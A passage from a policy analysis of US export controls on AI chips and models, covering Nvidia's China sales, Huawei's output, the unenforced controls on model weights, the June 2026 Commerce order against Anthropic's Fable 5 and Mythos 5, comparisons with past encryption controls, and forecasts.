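From August 2025 Washington was willing to license the H20, but Beijing would not let companies buy it freely. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had taken offense at Lutnick's remark about getting developers addicted. The newspaper also reported that in September the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centers had to use Chinese AI chips, and that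 projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly turned away the H200, just as Washington was moving to allow its export.

The collapse in Nvidia's legal sales after mid-2025 is therefore poor evidence of what American controls do by themselves, but decent evidence of the reaction they provoke. A government that has seen a foreign supplier cut off, restored and cut off again has good reason to prefer a domestic one, even if its products are worse.

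### What the controls cost American suppliers

Nvidia's sales to China grew despite the controls until 2025. They rose from $7.1 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2022, the last before the controls, to $17.1 billion in the year ending in January 2025. China's share of Nvidia's revenue still halved, from 26 to 13 percent, because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

The H20 ban of April 2025 was the first measure to do obvious damage. Besides the $4.5 billion write-off, Nvidia said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next. It later sold about $650 million of the H20 stock to a customer outside China. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on its own chip for China. Nvidia's Chinese sales were about $3 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, about 5 percent of its revenue, and $2.4 billion a year later.

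*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva, is a better guide to what export controls cost an ordinary supplier than the example of a company that can sell nearly everything it makes elsewhere. The economists tracked the American suppliers of Chinese companies newly placed under American export controls. Over the 20 days after an announcement, an affected supplier's shares did about 2.5 percent worse than expected, which wiped out an average of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in all. Bank lending to the suppliers fell afterward, as did their profitability and employment.

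The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls, which suggests that companies avoid risky sales as well as banned ones. The economists found no evidence that suppliers replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. The study is a limited measure of cost because a fall in share prices reflects investors' guesses about future profits, and because it covers controls on named customers, while the AI chip rules restrict products.

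### What would have happened without the controls

Beijing has subsidized a domestic chip industry since at least 2014, when a national plan set the goal of leading every part of the industry by 2030 and came with a $26.1 billion investment fund, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*. The controls therefore don't explain the whole rise of Huawei's processors. But Chinese companies mostly kept buying Nvidia's chips while they could, and DeepSeek's experience with R2 shows why. Without the controls, Huawei would still have had state support but fewer customers.

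The controls probably helped Huawei find buyers but hurt its ability to supply them, and supply matters more at present. Chinese memory makers can't meet the demand from Chinese chip designers, so an extra customer does little to raise Huawei's output. The common argument that each banned Nvidia chip helps Huawei will be stronger in a few years if memory becomes plentiful and software becomes Huawei's main constraint. The customers Huawei gains now will have helped it fix its software by then.

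Timing also makes the controls hard to judge. Chinese developers trained their models of 2024 and 2025 largely on chips they had bought legally, such as the H800, or could still rent abroad. Huawei filled orders with silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Most of these sources are only now running out or closing. Meanwhile, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and the largest models may need millions by 2030, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. A shortage that delays a developer by a few months today could set it back further when the leading training run is a hundred times larger.

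The best case for the controls rests on total computing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argued in December 2025 that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND, in a commentary summarized by Longterm Wiki, argues that comparing benchmark scores is the wrong test, because computing power also determines how widely a country can use its models. An army or an economy that runs millions of copies of a model needs far more chips than the lab that trained it. On this view, two countries whose models score equally can still gain very unequal advantages from them.

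Critics can point out that after four years of controls, China's best models are only months behind, and Chinese companies lead in open-weight models and control more than half of their home market. Jensen Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking is hard to take seriously given Epoch AI's figures (ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* sets out the dispute). A more careful critic can accept those figures and still doubt that an eight-month lag is worth the lost sales, the strain on allies and the Chinese government's determination never to depend on American chips again.

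China has much less computing power than the United States, and Huawei can't make up the difference before 2028 on any estimate that Epoch AI considers plausible. How much of the shortage comes from the controls and how much from smaller budgets is still uncertain, because no one can observe how DeepSeek would have done with all the chips it wanted. The next year should be more informative than the last four, because Huawei's stock of foreign memory is nearly gone and the grace period for large Chinese customers of foreign data centers ends in February 2027. If Chinese models fall more months behind American ones after that, the controls were working with a delay. If the lag stays at eight months or less while Huawei's output is still a few percent of Nvidia's, computing power matters less to the quality of models than the designers of the controls assumed.

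## Export controls on AI models, January 2025 to November 2026

Chip controls limit AI models only indirectly, by making them harder to train and run. The United States has also tried twice to control the models themselves. In January 2025 BIS restricted the files that hold the most advanced models, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted who could use two of them. BIS never enforced the first control, and the second lasted 18 days.

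### Weights on the control list

The first control was entry 4E091, the part of the Diffusion Rule that covered model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why BIS controlled weights. Outsiders can often find a model's design in published papers or reconstruct it, but the design is useless without the weights, which take thousands of advanced chips months to produce. Anyone who obtains the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily. Unlike a server smuggled into China, stolen weights can be copied for any number of users.

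BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. An H100 for large servers performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. At that speed, 10,000 of them would take about four months to reach the threshold, but training would take longer in practice because chips seldom run at full speed. BIS called the amount of computing a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures. It did not control smaller models because companies already stored those models' weights all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

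Exporters would have needed a license to send weights above the threshold abroad, and BIS would normally have refused one outside the rule's first tier of 18 allies. Companies based in those countries could have received the weights without a license if they took certain security measures. A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips covered by American rules. American and allied companies would not have needed a license to share weights with their own foreign employees.

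The control did not affect people who used a model through an app or over a network connection. BIS wanted foreigners to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places.

### Why BIS left out published weights

Entry 4E091 did not cover open-weight models. BIS knew of none above the threshold and judged the best ones weaker than the best closed models. It also thought their benefits outweighed their risks "for now," since small companies used them for tasks like translation and independent researchers could study their dangers.

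BIS also exempted closed models that were no better than the best open model, because there would be little reason to steal them. If a developer had published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ training operations to match, closed models trained with less than that would no longer have been controlled. The limit would therefore have risen automatically, unlike the computer limits of the 1990s, which presidents had to keep raising.

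The exemption had a weakness because BIS planned to compare models by their average results on widely used benchmarks. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to American models in popular rankings in July 2026 but did far worse on cyberattack tasks. If the rule had been in force, publishing Kimi K3 could have exempted American models with much stronger hacking abilities from controls.

In May 2025 BIS shelved the whole Diffusion Rule. A draft rule to repeal parts of it went to the White House budget office in February 2026, but BIS withdrew the draft two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Entry 4E091 therefore stayed on the list, unenforced, until the November 2026 rule deleted it.

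### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against use in hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, went to a limited group. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company by letter to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either version. Officials were concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that foreign military intelligence services might exploit the model's hacking abilities.

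The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties." According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check users' nationalities in that time. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, in the 2018 Act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The second lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the second power is tied to particular countries and that nobody had used it to restrict every foreigner.

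Treating the use of a model over a network as an export was also new. It contradicted BIS's published opinions, and Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. Lutnick's order depended on the bureau already having that power. BIS did not adopt this interpretation in its November rule on data centers.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

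### The government's case

Press accounts differ on how much Lutnick explained. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, found no basis in the letter for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, found one, the fear that the models could be diverted to China, Russia and other countries of concern. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick could have named the legal category of risk without giving facts to support it.

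He could have cited several facts. Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Amazon's researchers had found the way around the safeguards, and the administration said Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

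A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If that is true, officials reversed that decision within three days because of one report.

### Anthropic's objection and the open letter

Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set by law. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one such finding, and argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

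Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 80 security specialists had signed it by June 14, and nearly 150 by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included staff of Nvidia, Adobe and Google. They argued that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good," since American and Chinese competitors could do similar work (Kahn, *'Fix this code'*, 2026). They also thought it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were improving.

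These two arguments conflict, because if other models were nearly as good, defenders could switch to them and lose little. The letter is more persuasive about the bypass, which by most accounts unlocked only abilities that other models also had. Mythos's rarer ability to chain several flaws into a complete attack was a better reason for concern, but the reported technique did not unlock it.

### How the order ended

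On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline. Four days later he withdrew the order entirely, in return for three commitments:

- Anthropic would look for security risks in the models and deal with them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for these and future models.
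- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI, the government's AI testing office, checked the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong," according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was developing a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. It also promised the government more testing before release.

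Lutnick reserved the right to require licenses again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026)). Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Such a review is hard to call voluntary when the official asking for it has just taken a competitor's product off the market. On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

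### What the order had in common with earlier controls

Katie Moussouris, who helped the United States renegotiate Wassenaar's entries on intrusion software, thought the government had repeated the mistake of 2013, when the original text accidentally covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. Writing for her company, Luta Security, she argued that the Fable order also hurt defenders and did nothing to stop attackers.

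Anthropic had asked her to review the Amazon researchers' paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Other signatories of the open letter therefore had to rely largely on her account and Anthropic's. She argued that the model had only repaired code and tested the repair, as defenders ask it to do every day. Because a model must find a flaw to repair it, she thought blocking this behavior would make the model worse at defense.

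Anthropic's filter showed that a company could block the technique. But Anthropic also described the blocked behavior as routine defensive work, which supports her view that the fix would hinder defenders.

In 2017, Wassenaar's members exempted know-how shared to fix flaws or respond to attacks. A similar exemption would be hard to apply to an AI model, because an AI company may receive the same request from a defender and an attacker, whereas a researcher who reports a flaw to the software's maker has an obvious purpose. Lutnick's partial exemption of June 26 instead depended on who the customer was, as the 1998 encryption exceptions for banks and insurers had. Critics objected that the government had not explained how it chose the "trusted" organizations.

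The nationality test failed because, as with encryption software, the supplier had no reliable way to keep foreigners out. The friend who posted PGP with the label "US only" could not stop foreigners from downloading it, and Netscape put its weaker browser on the internet because foreigners could reach it there. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that many people use a model through their employer's software or through automated agents that send requests on their behalf, so checking passports when a customer opens an account would not show who was using the model.

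Both times, the controls hurt American users, whom the law did not restrict. In the 1990s, software companies gave most of them the weaker export version of their products, and for 18 days Anthropic could offer most of them only its less powerful models. BIS had foreseen part of this problem in 2025, when it exempted foreign employees from the control on model weights, but the June 12 order had no such exemption.

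The order was also inconsistent with the government's chip policy. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly worked for the Trump administration, found it absurd to favor selling advanced chips to China while barring the British from American models.

### What an owner can switch off

Encryption was hard to control because people could copy it. Once volunteers abroad had PGP, neither Zimmermann nor the government could take it back. Users of Fable 5 never had a copy of the model and only sent requests to computers running it, so Anthropic could cut off users worldwide in one evening. No control on encryption or intrusion software ever took effect so completely. The harm was just as immediate, which helps explain why the government and the company settled within three weeks, while the encryption dispute lasted years.

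This power lasts only as long as the developer keeps the weights to itself, since an order to Anthropic wouldn't stop anyone who had a stolen or published copy and enough chips to run it. The power also doesn't cover other countries' models or open-weight ones, many of which Moussouris expected to match Fable and Mythos within months. Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattack tasks suggest that they had not caught up by July. Until they do, an order like Lutnick's can deny foreign users something they can't get elsewhere.

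## What explains the pattern, and what it predicts for chip controls

Lutnick's order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, while rules on encryption exports are still in force more than 25 years after officials lifted the limits on key length. Any explanation of why export controls grow and weaken has to account for both.

| Control | What mainly made the rules grow | What mainly weakened them | How long the strictest version lasted |
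|---|---|---|---|
| Computer speed limits | Congress's reaction to American computers in a Russian weapons laboratory | Ordinary machines overtook the limits | Six months to three and a half years for each limit from 1996 to 2001 |
| Encryption | Exceptions for banks, merchants and other customers | Software companies' campaign in Congress | 40-bit limit: from 1992 to 1997 for companies that promised key recovery, to 1998 for others |
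| Intrusion software | Human rights concerns, then exceptions for security work | Objections from technology companies and researchers | The 2015 proposal never took effect |
| AI chips | Gaps that Chinese buyers used | Nvidia's campaign and trade bargaining with China | October 2022 to January 2026 for chips like the H100 |
| AI models | Fear of theft and of foreign military use | Industry opposition, and no way to tell foreign users from American ones | Weights: never enforced. June 2026 order: 18 days |

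### Why the rules grow

Evasion best explains why the chip rules grew. BIS issued the October 2023 rule after Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall outside the first one, the foundry rule after researchers found TSMC's silicon in a Huawei product, and the November 2026 rule after Chinese companies had spent years renting chips abroad. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts more weight on the reverse effect, in which a longer list weakens enforcement and tempts allies to defect. That effect does not explain well how the chip leaks began, and a shorter list would have left the H800 on sale.

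The gaps also tend to stay open for a while. Gregory Allen, whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, said that Chinese customers and their suppliers look for loopholes every day, while the government had shown it could manage about one update a year.

Evasion explains much less about the encryption rules. By 1998 they were longer than ever, mostly because the bureau kept adding customers who were allowed to buy more. Those additions came from bargaining with industry, as did most of the conditions later written into the exception for hacking tools.

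Officials also have reason to fear blame for loosening a control. During the Biden administration, Representative Mike Gallagher complained that the loopholes were wide enough for China's navy to sail through. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that he or she fought every day to keep the list short while the Defense Department and other agencies pushed to lengthen it. By September 2026 the parties had switched roles. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi.

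Presidents loosen controls despite the blame. Clinton raised the computer limits five times between January 1996 and January 2001, and Trump allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200. The blame seems to take effect later, through Congress. Lawmakers imposed the notification and inspection rules on computers 22 months after Clinton's 1996 increase. A year after Trump announced the H200 sales, three bills to tighten the chip controls were close to passing. If a president loosens a control by announcement, Congress may therefore write a stricter one into law.

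New foreign policy aims mostly add names to the lists of restricted customers. Washington has put Chinese companies on the Entity List for helping Iran's military, supplying weapons to Russia and helping repress the Uyghurs, and it added six aerospace companies after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. The aims have broadened over decades. Writing in early 2023, the historians Krige and Daniels traced the goal of staying at least one generation ahead to the 1970s. They argued that competition from Japanese chip makers in the 1980s then led officials to treat economic strength as part of national security. But a control with several purposes is easier to trade away. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies to get a truce over rare earths, a reason unrelated to how well the rule worked.

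A control with a fixed threshold covers more products as technology improves, even if the rule is never amended. The 4,800 TPP limit was just below the score of Nvidia's best chip in 2020 and is now about 12 percent of the score of a Blackwell chip. The limit on computing power rented abroad, 12 million TPP, will tighten in the same way. As in the 1990s, exporters will ask for higher limits as the old ones reach more ordinary equipment. An early example is the gaming cards that BIS exempted or put under lighter rules in 2023.

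### Why officials patch the rules instead of rewriting them

Legal scholars have studied the same growth in other fields, mainly environmental law. Ruhl and Salzman (2003), in *Mozart and the Red Queen*, argued that even if every rule were efficient, clear and legitimate, the number of rules could still do harm because rules interact. A company may understand each rule and still fail to comply with all of them together. By almost any measure they tried, American regulation had grown for fifty years, and they expected growth to outpace what they called "regulatory erosion."

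That fits the text of export controls well but explains little about how strict they are, since exceptions also add text. The point about interaction is stronger. In 2022 BIS had to amend its encryption exception because sellers could otherwise have escaped the new rules on hacking tools by adding encryption to their tools.

The chip rules may have produced a more expensive example. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance saying that selling advanced AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China requires a license, but that companies could keep running the chips they already had. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, inferred that American companies had been making such sales illegally, perhaps for more than a year. Confusion could explain some of these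 sales, because the unenforced Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations, mixed with older requirements.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives another reason for accumulation. Courts and Congress cannot easily judge the substance of technical decisions, so they add layers of procedure that gradually make agencies less able to act. This describes the 1997 computer law, which left Commerce with a backlog of about 700 inspections, but not BIS in general, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the procedures that slow other agencies. BIS can change a rule overnight, which makes patching easy.

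Patching is also politically safer than rewriting. A patch antagonizes only the few companies that were using the gap it closes, while a rewrite reopens every earlier compromise. Chip makers, most cloud companies and the European Commission opposed the Diffusion Rule, which was the closest thing to a new design for the chip controls, and BIS abandoned it before most of it applied. The foundry rule issued the same week closed one gap and is still in force.

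Ruhl and Salzman's "Mozart and the Red Queen" illustrates this choice with the emperor in *Amadeus*, who tells Mozart to cut a few notes, and Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run to stay in the same place. Ruhl and Salzman doubted that cutting individual rules would solve a problem that comes from the whole collection. BIS has kept revising its rules to keep up, and it probably has to, because buyers find a new gap every year.

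### Why the controls weaken

Of the usual explanations for why controls weaken, losses concentrated in a few companies fit the most cases. The companies know what a control costs them, while its benefits are spread across the country and hard to see. Software companies in the 1990s, Google in 2015 and Nvidia in 2025 all won changes to the controls. Losses do not determine when a control weakens, though. Software companies fought the encryption limits for most of a decade before they had enough votes in Congress. Industry can also split, as when Amazon and Microsoft backed a bill that Nvidia opposed. American chip-equipment makers have had less success than Nvidia, although the Asia Society describes the damage to them as major.

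Foreign supply alone has had less effect on export controls than is often assumed. GAO found few foreign competitors when the United States raised its computer export limits, and officials dismissed lists of foreign encryption products for six years. Washington responded quickly when the European Union freed its own encryption trade in 2000, which suggests that rule changes by rival governments matter more than the availability of rival products.

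Copying made the PGP investigation look pointless and would have undermined any long-term control on published model weights. But most people used whatever encryption came with their software, so copying alone did not end the limits on encryption exports.

Disagreements among allies seriously damaged CoCom. Since 2022, however, allies have mostly adopted or tolerated American chip rules, sometimes under pressure. The United States itself has made the largest retreats, in one case because China could withhold rare earths.

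Technical progress was the decisive factor in export controls on computers, but it affects controls on AI chips in two opposite ways. It makes old limits look absurdly low, and it also makes the chips China can still buy or build less adequate for the newest models.

### Lewis and the satellite makers

James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, believes that most dual-use controls make American companies lose markets and deny rivals very little. In an essay for CEPA, he uses satellites as an example. Until 1997, Washington let China launch American-made satellites. Chinese engineers used what they learned to improve their rockets, while dozens of American experts inspected the rockets and watched the launches. The United States then blocked exports of satellites and their parts to China, even when the parts were inside European satellites. European governments subsidized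 replacements for the American parts, some small American suppliers left the business, and China went on improving its rockets. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

Those figures do not separate the effect of the controls from that of European subsidies. But European manufacturers advertised their products as free of American rules, which strongly suggests that customers cared about those rules.

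Lewis's other examples vary in strength. He writes that strict controls on machine tools after the Toshiba affair drove American toolmakers out of business, but Japanese competitors had already been taking their customers for years. He also says the United States lost the market for imaging satellites because it approved sales too slowly, which is a complaint about licensing more than about the controls themselves.

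The satellite case is a better warning about American allies than about China. Europe was able to replace the American parts because it already had an aerospace industry that could make them. The closest parallel today would be a Dutch, Japanese or South Korean company removing American chips from its chip-making machines to escape the December 2024 rule. That would weaken the controls directly, because American jurisdiction over foreign machines depends on those parts.

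Lewis supports some controls. He counts those on the know-how for military jet engines as a success. In an earlier CSIS essay, *The End of Export Controls*, he wrote that blocking chip-making equipment had set China back years and that the best policy was to sell China chips but not the means to make them. ITIF (2025), a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, likewise wanted to keep the equipment controls and loosen the limits on chips.

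The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow, since hardly anyone in the debate wants to sell China the best chipmaking machines. Lewis and Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argue that withholding finished chips pushes China to develop its own. Withholding them probably does give China a motive, but as long as Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers, selling more Nvidia chips to China would do little to slow it.

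### Lind and Mastanduno's forecast

Lind and Mastanduno expect the chip controls to weaken even though semiconductors are close to the ideal case for export controls. They think controls on a scarce technology work best at first, before the target adapts and the supplier countries tire of the cost.

Three factors may explain why today's coalition is weaker than CoCom. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China, and South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking it. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government after another, which gives Chinese buyers time to stock up.

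They also think China uses what it obtains far better than the Soviet Union did. Chinese companies took foreign solar and battery technology and now supply about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries.

Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless advise against a new CoCom, which two other specialists, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, have proposed. A formal organization would make governments choose sides in public, and some might refuse. Lind and Mastanduno would rather keep the list short and avoid imposing American rules on allied companies.

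Events in the year after their article appeared in September 2025 partly supported their argument. Within weeks, China had used its rare earths as leverage, as they had warned it could, and the United States had suspended the affiliates rule. By January 2026, BIS was considering licenses for the H200. But Beijing and Nvidia had brought about these retreats, and the allies kept their own controls. In November 2026, Washington tightened the rules again. The evidence so far fits a control that alternately loosens and tightens better than one that steadily weakens.

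### The case that chips are different

Chris McGuire expects the chip controls to become more effective over time. He is defending a policy he worked on at the National Security Council under Biden, but he supports his argument with numbers that others can check.

Very few companies can make the advanced chips and chip-making equipment that China lacks. ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam produce the vast majority of advanced chip-making equipment, according to McGuire. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* reports that three American companies account for more than 75 percent of advanced chip design and that TSMC makes 80 to 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Inspectors therefore have far fewer companies to watch than they did when the controls targeted software that anyone could copy.

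The chips are also scarce. TSMC's chief executive has said that the supply of silicon wafers is what limits AI, and CNAS (2026) explains that chip manufacturers are wary of expanding because they overbuilt in response to inflated demand after the pandemic. A chip made for China therefore uses wafers, memory and packaging that could have gone into a chip for an American company. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in its analysis of H200 sales that some customers were offering double the usual price to secure supplies in 2026. Software was never scarce in this way, because selling a copy of an encryption program abroad took nothing away from American users.

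The chip shortage also makes the controls easier to maintain. Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes to other customers, so it loses less than the size of the Chinese market suggests. If chip factories catch up with demand, Nvidia will need Chinese customers much more, and its lobbying will probably become harder to resist.

In December 2025 McGuire calculated that Huawei produced less than 3 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and that the figure would fall to 1 percent in 2027. Under assumptions he considered very generous to Huawei, the figures were 5 percent in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate for that year is just under 4 percent, close to the generous case. Huawei has therefore done somewhat better than McGuire expected but is still far behind Nvidia.

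The American Enterprise Institute's (AEI) *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) seems to contradict him. It says that China's several hundred deep-ultraviolet machines can almost certainly print millions of pieces of high-end AI silicon in 2026. But a large Huawei processor uses two pieces, many pieces fail, and each finished processor is much slower than Nvidia's, so millions of pieces are compatible with the 4 percent figure. The AEI figures are better evidence that the equipment controls are leaking than that Huawei has caught up, and AEI wants tighter limits on the older machines.

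McGuire also thinks it is hard to sell China some advanced chips safely. An analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations argues that no policy allowing such sales can be both enforceable and protective of national security. It estimates that a million H200s would increase the AI computing power China installed in a year by 250 percent. Measured against Epoch AI's later figure for Huawei's 2026 output, the same number would add a little over 110 percent, which is still a very large increase.

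In the 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Sebastian Mallaby, who had supported the controls in 2022 but began to doubt them after DeepSeek's success, put several objections to McGuire. He pointed out that Huawei makes up for weaker phone chips by improving customers' photographs later on its own servers. McGuire replied that phone chips are small and easy to make well enough, whereas AI chips are large, fail more often and must keep up with a moving frontier. Mallaby also thought that a lead of three to six months might matter less than how fast each country puts AI to use.

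His most original objection was that the United States, by targeting China, gave up the chance to recruit it to help keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire answered that Chinese officials regard arms control as a trick that helped defeat the Soviet Union, and that a large American lead was safer than joint management. Neither can show what Beijing would have accepted in 2022.

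### Easier rules for safer chips

Another group would keep the controls but vary them with the design of the chip. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* set out a detailed version in 2025. At the time, the Diffusion Rule let a buyer in most countries order the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a license. Burga pointed out that a smuggler could set up a company within days for a few thousand dollars and use that allowance. He proposed cutting it to 200 chips in countries with a high risk of diversion, but leaving it at 1,700 for chips with approved safeguards. To qualify, a chip would have to resist tampering and either report its approximate location or slow down when moved to a banned place or used for banned work.

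The Diffusion Rule is gone, but the idea still applies to the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026. Burga does not want to use it for China or Russia, whose governments could probably defeat the safeguards.

His precedent is a 2016 rule in which BIS stopped treating the transfer of sensitive data as an export if strong encryption protected it throughout. Cloud companies now advertise that they meet the standard. An older precedent is less encouraging. From 1997, BIS let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in key recovery, but customers did not want key recovery. A chip that reports its location is closer to the 1997 condition, which gave officials access, than to the 2016 one, which gave buyers better protection. Buyers in Malaysia or Singapore might accept location reporting to avoid months of waiting for a license, but would otherwise have little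 reason to want it.

Burga admits that BIS lacks the staff to test safeguards, and would make the companies prove that their safeguards work. This is a sensible way to reduce smuggling, but it would do little about rented computing power unless the safeguards could also detect what a chip was being used for.

### How far the encryption analogy goes

The 1990s computer limits are a closer match for chip controls than encryption controls are, because they also covered physical machines from a few manufacturers and used a single figure for peak speed. Encryption software was different because volunteers could copy a program like PGP for free, which nobody can do with an H100.

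The analogy is better for remote access, because a Chinese company can use a chip without possessing it. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, February 2026) called remote access a path of least resistance around the controls. The November rule covers large rentals abroad, but apparently not rentals from data centers in the United States. A bill in Congress was meant to address those.

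Chatham House accepts that restricting hardware made sense in the Cold War, when hardware almost entirely determined computing power, but thinks better methods have weakened the link. That is true for any fixed task. Simulating a fighter jet takes a certain amount of computing, and once ordinary machines provide it, the control no longer serves its purpose. Similarly, 128-bit keys are enough for private email and will be for a long time.

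Training a leading AI model is different because the computing it needs keeps rising. Older chips can still train last year's models, but companies are competing to build models that need more computing. The controls should therefore hold back China's most advanced models, and its ability to serve them to many users, for longer than they hold back weapons design, much of which already runs on older chips. That fits somewhat awkwardly with BIS's original justification for the controls, which was based on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

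### Controls that lasted

The best-known cases overrepresent failures. Journalists and historians write more about controls that fail in public than about restrictions that work quietly for decades, and Lewis's list consists mostly of failures because he was arguing against controls.

Nuclear supply is the most important comparison. The main supplier countries have coordinated limits on nuclear exports since the 1970s. Lewis says in the CSIS essay that controls on technology for weapons of mass destruction do not work against China but are important for slowing Iran and North Korea. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons anyway, so even there the controls only delayed it. The limits on jet engine know-how and the Dutch ban on sending the most advanced lithography machines to China are similar cases.

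These controls cover items that have few suppliers, are useless without skills that are hard to buy, and have a civilian market small enough that suppliers can afford to refuse a sale. Nuclear suppliers also broadly agree on whom they fear. Lithography machines meet most of these conditions, although ASML gives up a good deal of business. Finished AI chips also have few suppliers, but their civilian market is enormous and buyers can run them with widely available skills. On this comparison, the equipment controls should last longer and do more than the limits on chips.

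The three older controls also look less like failures if judged only by whether the rules survived. BIS was still adjusting the computer limits in 2016, and its rules on encryption and intrusion software are in force today. Officials usually narrow a control until the companies that opposed it stop complaining, and they rarely abolish it.

### Six forecasts

The forecasts below are inferences from these cases, and the percentages are rough judgments. They treat a rule's survival and its effect as separate questions, because a rule can survive for decades after it has stopped having much effect.

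Three are about how long the rules last:

1. On December 31, 2029, an exporter will still need a license to send the fastest data-center AI chips then on sale to China. Likelihood: 90 percent. The older controls all outlived their strictest versions, and both parties in Congress support this one. A repeal, or an exception that covers those chips, would refute it.
2. By December 31, 2027, BIS will have loosened some part of the November 2026 rule by raising the 12 million TPP limit, adding an exemption or removing one of the five named countries. Likelihood: 65 percent. BIS softened its encryption rules in this way after companies commented. If the rule is unchanged or only stricter on that date, the forecast is wrong.
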